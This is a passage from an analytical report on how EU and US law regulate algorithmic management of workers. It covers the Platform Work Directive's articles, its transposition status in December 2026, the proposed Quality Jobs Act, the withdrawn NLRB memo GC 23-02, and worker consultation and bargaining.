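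### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), combines limits on data with human oversight and review. Its data rules apply to self-employed couriers as well as employees.

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to predict from personal data whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, including the rights to organise and to take collective action. It also bans them from inferring union membership or a person's health from data, and from processing private conversations between workers. A model built to forecast which riders will strike would clearly break these rules, but one that forecasts ordinary absences is a harder case, because it might partly predict strikes if its data included past strike days.

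Deliveroo's ranking would probably have complied with Article 7, because it did not predict strikes or infer who belonged to a union. To excuse a strike absence, a platform would still have to record the reason for it. Article 7 does not obviously forbid this when the rider reports the strike, because the platform has not predicted anything. But a platform that guessed from patterns of absence which riders were on strike, even to help them, might come closer to what the article bans.

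Other articles would have affected Deliveroo more. Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their systems and the relative importance of each, so the company could not have kept the whole basis of the ranking secret. Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate their systems' decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. A platform that finds a high risk of discrimination must take the steps needed to avoid it, which can include changing the system or ending its use.

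Article 10 also requires reviewers to have the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. Many smaller changes, such as a slightly lower rank, can remain automatic.

Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system made or supported. They can also ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. The definition of such systems mentions access to work, so a loss of booking priority would probably qualify. But on Antonio Prisco's figures to the Bologna court, a rider who dropped from the second booking window to the third would lose between 22 and 32 hours of work while waiting two weeks for an answer. If the decision infringed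 the rider's rights, the platform would have to correct it, or pay compensation if correction was no longer possible.

Another rule bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. It could apply to a delivery deadline that leaves no time to use the toilet. Unlike the rules on data, it covers only people with an employment relationship, so a platform could avoid it by showing that its couriers are self-employed. The directive makes this harder by presuming an employment relationship where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the couriers.

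Data protection authorities enforce the articles on data and oversight. They can fine platforms up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the maximum under European data protection law. Courts and authorities can also order platforms to hand over relevant evidence, but there may be little to examine if a platform has already deleted its shift records, as Foodinho did.

### After the deadline of 2 December 2026

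The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written the directive into national law. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France's labour minister had already said the country would be late.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Until a late country adopts the directive, a courier there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company and has to rely on data protection law and existing national law. No country has applied the new rules for long enough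 to show whether they work.

Most scored workers are not platform workers, so the directive will not cover them even when every country has adopted it. The EU's AI Act offers them some protection, but EPRS (2026) notes that it requires employers only to inform workers before using high-risk AI and to ensure human oversight. Aloisi and De Stefano add that some scoring tools fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Many simple rules that deduct hours or add attendance points probably fall outside it too. Data protection law covers those rules if they use personal data, but a company can comply with that law and still set an unreasonable target.

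The European Commission plans to address part of this gap with a Quality Jobs Act. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) listed algorithmic management among five areas for action. The aim is to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. The consultation closed on 28 September.

As of early December, the Commission had not proposed the Act. EFBWW, a federation of construction workers' unions, reported that 800 workers rallied in Brussels on 1 December ahead of the Act's publication. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gives 15 December as the expected date and says unions were already asking the Commission to rework the Act. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* says the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws.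 Even a strong proposal could take years to help anyone. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before countries had to apply it.

Employers question whether the EU needs another law. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök sets out the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's view that the EU already has extensive rules on working conditions. The confederation argues that, before proposing another law, the Commission should prove that better guidance or enforcement could not close any gap. It also argues that more rules would add administrative work and legal uncertainty, and make it harder for companies to invest and reorganise. Safety law already requires employers to assess risks such as stress.

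Some of the evidence supports this objection. The Bologna court ruled against Deliveroo's ranking under ordinary discrimination law, and the American judge who examined Amazon's deductions applied a 1935 statute. Overlapping rules are also a problem. A delivery platform that uses AI may have to meet separate requirements for human oversight under data protection law, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, each with its own definitions.

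But better enforcement would not help workers whom a law does not cover. The Italian unions won in Bologna partly because a 2019 law had extended discrimination protection to self-employed riders, while a Florence court turned unions away when they relied on an older law. Aloisi and De Stefano propose a common set of rights for all sectors and technologies, which would address this problem. It could reduce overlap if it replaced some of the existing rules, but would increase it if legislators added it to them.

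The union federation industriAll Europe wants more than guidance. Its demands include regulation based on a "human in control principle", but the phrase doesn't specify how much control the human should have. In the cases from Bellmawr and Washington State, a manager had control over the result and the worker still lost, so a new law would also have to specify which reasons the manager must accept.

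### The American test that never became law

In October 2022 the National Labor Relations Board's General Counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a test that would have assessed an employer's monitoring and management practices as a whole. In Memo GC 23-02, she asked the Board to presume a violation of Section 8(a)(1) if the practices together would tend to prevent a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity. The worker would not have had to prove a hostile motive.

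The employer could then respond that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, meaning that it could not meet the need with less damage to employees' rights. If it showed this, the Board would weigh the need against those rights. Even if the need outweighed the rights, the employer would normally have to tell employees what technology it used on them, why, and how it used the information.

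Amazon's attendance system would have had trouble passing the second step. The company had a legitimate interest in attendance, but a less damaging method was available, since it could restore strikers' hours and keep the system. A scanner that logs every pause would be harder to judge. It might discourage workers from discussing a petition, but the employer could argue that it needed the same data to run the warehouse, as Amazon successfully did in Hannover. The test would not have protected someone who went to the toilet alone, because that is not joint action.

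The memo was a prosecutor's proposal that the Board never adopted. In February 2025 the acting General Counsel, William Cowen, withdrew it and several others in the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*. He cited a backlog of cases that was "no longer sustainable" and warned that an agency that tried to do everything might accomplish nothing. He gave no specific objection to the test.

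Cowen's withdrawal of the memo did not change the statute. Employers still may not spy on union activity, raise quotas to punish organising or enforce quotas more strictly against union supporters. Where workers have a union, the employer generally has to bargain before it introduces a new monitoring or disciplinary system. *Advance Pierre Foods*, the decision on attendance points for strikers, did not depend on the memo. The judge in Amazon's unpaid-time cases ruled against the company two days before the withdrawal.

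The change affects which cases reach a judge, because workers cannot bring their own lawsuit for this kind of violation. A complaint that a rate and idle-time system as a whole discourages organising is now less likely to reach a judge than a complaint about specific hours deducted after a strike.

### Consultation and bargaining

Consultation could catch a harmful rule before it affects anyone. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez tested this for the OECD using a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members from three German manufacturing firms discussed how to change the design. They agreed on versions that they judged would preserve the productivity gains while improving the jobs.

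The result is encouraging for breaks and reasonable pace, where an employer may benefit from better-rested staff. It is weaker evidence of how a real system would work in use, because the participants judged the outcome of a simulation. All three firms were also in a country where works councils have legal rights over monitoring technology, and an employer that can ignore its workers' advice might not make the same compromises. Consultation also does not guarantee that workers' representatives will object, since the works council in Winsen supported Amazon's monitoring.

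Many firms consult less widely than the experiment did. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, says 63% of firms in the OECD survey reported consulting workers, but mostly consulted managers. TUAC also cites evidence from Nordic countries that workers suffer less from these systems when they have substantial influence over company decisions. Firms that give workers such influence may also treat them better in other ways, so the influence may not be the only cause.

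The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. The representatives can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. An expert would help them recalculate a score or test an exemption, which few could do alone. But the platform can still go ahead if they disagree. Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover both the decision to introduce a system and its design, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation have little influence.

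Bargaining could also solve part of the recording problem. A union and an employer could agree in advance to drop strike days from everyone's score, or to let an outside body hold the balances. Both sides may gain from such an agreement on breaks, but an employer has much less to gain from making strikes safer, so the union would probably have to offer something in return or put pressure on the company. The union's main means of pressure is a strike, so a score that makes workers afraid to strike would weaken its bargaining position.
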